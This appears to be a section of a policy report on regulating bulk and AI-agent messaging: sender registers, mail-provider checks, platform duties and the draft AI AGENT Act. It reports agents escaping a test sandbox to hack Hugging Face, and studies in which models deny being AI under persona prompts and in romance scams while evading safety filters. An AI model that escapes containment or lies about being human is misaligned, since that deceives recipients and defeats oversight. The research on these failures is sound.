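Phone networks in some countries can mark a text even if its sender discloses nothing. A business text often shows a name, such as a bank's, instead of a phone number. Scammers could once send texts under that name, and the recipient's phone would put the fake texts in the same thread as the bank's real ones.

Since 31 January 2023, Singapore has required organisations to register any name they use as the sender of a text. If a text arrives under an unregistered name, the network replaces that name with "Likely-SCAM".

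Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, reported that scams through text messages fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. This is little evidence of the label's effect, because the label had not yet been introduced and registration was still voluntary. The earlier quarter also included an unusually large wave of texts impersonating one bank, OCBC, and banks had since stopped putting links in their texts.

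Australia planned a similar register for July 2026, with the milder label "Unverified". India requires businesses to register their sender names, and since 2025 each name has carried a suffix that shows the type of message: P for promotional, S for service, T for transactional and G for government.

These systems fix the main weakness of "ADV", which was that a spammer who left it out looked like any other sender. In Singapore, a sender who doesn't register gets a worse label than those who do. The network adds the label, so the sender can't alter its spelling as Korean spammers did.

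Registration doesn't cover texts from ordinary phone numbers, and a scammer may be able to register a front company. Registration also doesn't show whether an AI system wrote the text. An Indian-style suffix for AI messages would depend on senders being honest about their use of AI.

Wrongly marking honest senders is a serious problem. Suppose 20,000 honest organisations send texts and 3% of them fail to register, while 200 scammers also stay unregistered. The network then marks 600 honest senders and 200 scammers, so three-quarters of the marked senders are honest. A rule for AI senders should use a neutral label such as "Unverified", which would be true of all 800, rather than "Likely-SCAM", which would be false for the 600 honest ones.

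### South Korea's fines for neglecting prevention

In South Korea, an amendment that cleared the cabinet in March 2026 sets fines of up to 6% of related sales for illegal spammers and for text-message companies that neglect their duty to prevent spam, DigitalToday reports. The government can also confiscate the profits. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so autumn 2026 at the earliest.

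The old maximum was 30 million won. A 6% fine exceeds that only if a company's related sales are above 500 million won, or roughly $330,000. For a texting company with related sales of 10 billion won, the maximum would be 600 million won, 20 times the old one. A presidential decree will set the detailed rules for calculating the fine.

This approach applies to a domestic company that ignores its clients' spam, even when the clients are abroad. It would have less effect on a new agent platform with many users and little revenue, so a rule for platforms should add a fixed minimum penalty. It could also make companies refuse honest clients who look risky. The law should therefore punish a failure to take specified precautions, not every unlawful message that gets through.

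Korea also plans to require anyone who advertises through bulk text services to use a certified company. This resembles a register, but certification applies to the company transmitting the texts rather than to each advertiser.

### How a mail provider could verify a declared AI sender

Email providers could adapt Singapore's system by marking only unregistered bulk senders, since they shouldn't mark every private person who hasn't registered. The register should cover all bulk senders, because a provider can count messages but can't reliably tell whether AI wrote them. Each sender should have to declare whether AI agents send its mail. An operator who wants to hide the AI would then have to lie when registering, stay unregistered or keep the volume low.

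An older proposal, *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification*, divides the work in a similar way. A mailing list puts an identifier in a header field, and the recipient's mail server drops the message unless the recipient has approved the list. The recipient unsubscribes by removing that approval, which doesn't require the list owner's cooperation.

For AI outreach, the process could work like this, with Larkfield again using an agent on Oakpost to write to the dental practice:

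1. Oakpost proves its legal identity to the register and declares that AI agents send all mail from a particular domain.
2. Oakpost adds a header field to Larkfield's email, stating that an AI agent sent it and giving a code for Larkfield's account. Its DKIM signature covers the field.
3. The practice's mail provider checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and looks up the domain in the register.
4. The provider applies the practice's own setting, which might be to show a notice, use a separate folder or refuse the message.
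5. If the receptionist reports the email as spam, the provider sends the code back to Oakpost, which can stop all of Larkfield's agents.

Yahoo already sends senders copies of spam complaints about mail they have signed with DKIM, so the last step needs little new technology. The code lets Oakpost find the operator without revealing the operator's identity to every mail provider.

| Message received | Provider's response |
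|---|---|
| AI field from a registered domain, with a valid signature | Show that an AI agent on a verified platform sent it, and apply the recipient's setting |
| AI field from an unregistered domain | Show the AI notice, and add that the sender is unverified |
| No AI field, from a domain registered for AI mail only | Refuse it |
| No AI field, from an unregistered domain sending in bulk | Mark it "unregistered bulk sender" |
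| No AI field, from an unregistered domain sending a few messages | Deliver it through the normal filters |

The last row shows the main gap. Someone who runs an agent at home and sends 25 emails a day looks like an ordinary correspondent. A hijacked account would also get through if the attacker sent only a few messages.

A legal deadline could speed up adoption. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to authenticate their email, and the share using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Those agencies were a known group under one government, so commercial senders would probably comply more slowly.

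Bulk senders also lose some anonymity when they register. A register could keep their legal names private and publish only their domains, but an activist with a large newsletter might reasonably distrust whoever holds the names. Political newsletters should be able to stay off the register without being marked for it, even though some senders would pretend to be political to avoid registering.

### Duties for agent platforms

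A platform can act before a message reaches any mail provider. A rule could give it four duties.

| Duty | What the platform would do |
|---|---|
| Default disclosure | Add a fixed first sentence and a signed header field to every message |
| One opt-out | Check a shared list of refusals before any agent sends |
| A limit per recipient | Allow one first message to each person every 30 days across all agents, with no reminders |
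| Logs | Record the operator's instructions, the source of the address, the message, any human approval and the opt-out check |

The platform should add the disclosure with ordinary software after the agent finishes writing. If the platform only instructs the agent to disclose, the operator may be able to override that instruction.

The limit per recipient would have cut the 40 emails Sebo received in a week to one. It applies before Sebo has refused anything, when an opt-out can't help. If ten platforms used it, they could still send Sebo up to ten first messages a month. A poor pitch could also use up a platform's only first message to Sebo that month and block a useful one. The platform could hold messages for a day and send the most relevant, but it would then be choosing between its own users.

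Logs are cheap to store. Two million emails a day at 20 kilobytes each would take up 40 gigabytes a day, or about 15 terabytes a year. The bigger concern is privacy, since the logs would contain strangers' addresses and replies. A regulator should see only the records relevant to a suspected violation, and the platform should delete old ones after a fixed period.

These duties work well on a platform that controls its agents' mailboxes. They don't affect someone who hosts an agent independently. They may fail when an agent operates its user's webmail through a browser, because the message never passes through the platform's mail system.

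An agent could even escape the platform's controls. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation that found about 700 agents carried out the attack. Although the attack was far more serious than unsolicited email, it shows why mail providers need their own checks.

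### Whether AI models admit to being AI

A model developer's safeguards can remain in place when the model runs in a self-hosted agent. *Disclosure By Design*, mainly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how reliably models disclose that they are AI when asked. The researchers asked six text models 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" under 35 sets of instructions. They repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model.

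| Instructions to the model | How often it said it was AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Nearly always for most models |
| Play a named person | Less than half the time for most models |
| Play a person and never say you are AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |
| The same, after an added instruction to disclose AI when asked | Still less than 25% of the time |

The second row matters for ordinary businesses because an operator who names an agent Sarah may cause it to deny being AI without asking it to lie. The last row shows why a platform shouldn't rely on a written instruction to the agent.

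The tests used single questions in English, so they don't show what happens in a long email thread. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are old as of December 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers published their test code, so a regulator could repeat the experiment on current models.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, found a similar failure in a more harmful setting, romance scams, in which criminals build trust over weeks before asking for an investment. Systems from all the major vendors they tested impersonated humans and denied being AI, even when explicitly prompted to disclose it. Three popular safety filters caught none of the scam conversations, probably because the messages seem friendly and harmless until the scammer asks for money.

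In the same study, 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent, and participants complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operator's. The sample is small, but the result suggests that hiding the use of AI can help a scammer even if the scammer makes no false claim about an investment.

Developers could train models to keep disclosing that they are AI even when instructed not to, or add a filter that detects questions about identity and corrects false answers. *Disclosure By Design* recommends testing both. A law could require developers to publish the results of standard tests and fix models that routinely claim to be human.

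Even a perfect safeguard of this kind would work only when somebody asks, so it can't help a recipient who doesn't reply to the email. An operator could also train the behaviour out of an open-weight model or remove the filter.

The stricter safeguard would also burden honest users. A real salesperson called Sarah might ask a model to draft a reply to "Are you a human?" The correct draft is "Yes", even though an AI writes it. A developer that sees only the text may not know whether Sarah or an agent will send the reply. The stricter safeguard should therefore apply when the model itself is conducting the conversation, which the platform can usually tell more easily than the developer.

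### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A public register could at least identify the companies that run agents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill to create one, and he introduced the bill on 21 July. It went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft of the bill, is mainly about competition. It would let people choose an outside agent to shop, manage accounts or interact with others on large online platforms. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month would have to give registered agents access on fair terms, and the FTC could remove an agent provider that broke the rules.

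The duties in the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office protect the person using the agent. An agent must protect that user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and follow the user's reasonable expectations. A summary from the same office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), adds that agents must make clear to websites and online services that they have valid authorisation. Neither document requires an agent to tell the recipient of a message that it is an AI.

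Whether an agent that emails strangers would have to register depends on how it sends the message.

| How the agent sends email | Registration under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Through the bill's special interface to a user's account at a very large mail service | Required |
| From an agent platform's own domain | Probably not required |
| By operating the user's browser | Unclear |

The first row can include self-hosted agents, because the draft treats someone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. Most of the iLands emails would probably fall in the second row, because delivering a message to a Gmail user isn't the same as asking Google for access to somebody's account. On the third row, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a browser and act as the user.

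The record-keeping duty is also poorly suited to enforcing disclosure. An agent must keep real-time records and show them to its user on request, but the draft exempts records the user has told the agent to delete. A user whose agent sent sales emails without disclosing that it was an AI could apparently erase the best evidence. A disclosure law should override that exemption for messages to other people.

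Other parts of the draft would be more useful. Large platforms could limit how many requests an agent makes and charge a reasonable fee for any above the limit, which might discourage bulk mail from users' accounts. NIST, the government's standards agency, would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for online messaging and for checking an agent's identity and registration. Those standards could support the signed header field that mail providers need.

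Tech Policy Press noted that some of the conditions the draft depends on, including privacy and security protections, weren't yet in place. Registration would also create extra work for small developers and hobbyists, who might have to identify themselves to the FTC before connecting an agent to their own accounts.

To cover outreach, Congress would have to extend registration to platforms that send agents' messages from the platforms' own domains, and add a duty to inform the recipient. It could exempt people who use an agent only to read or organise their own mail, since they aren't messaging strangers.
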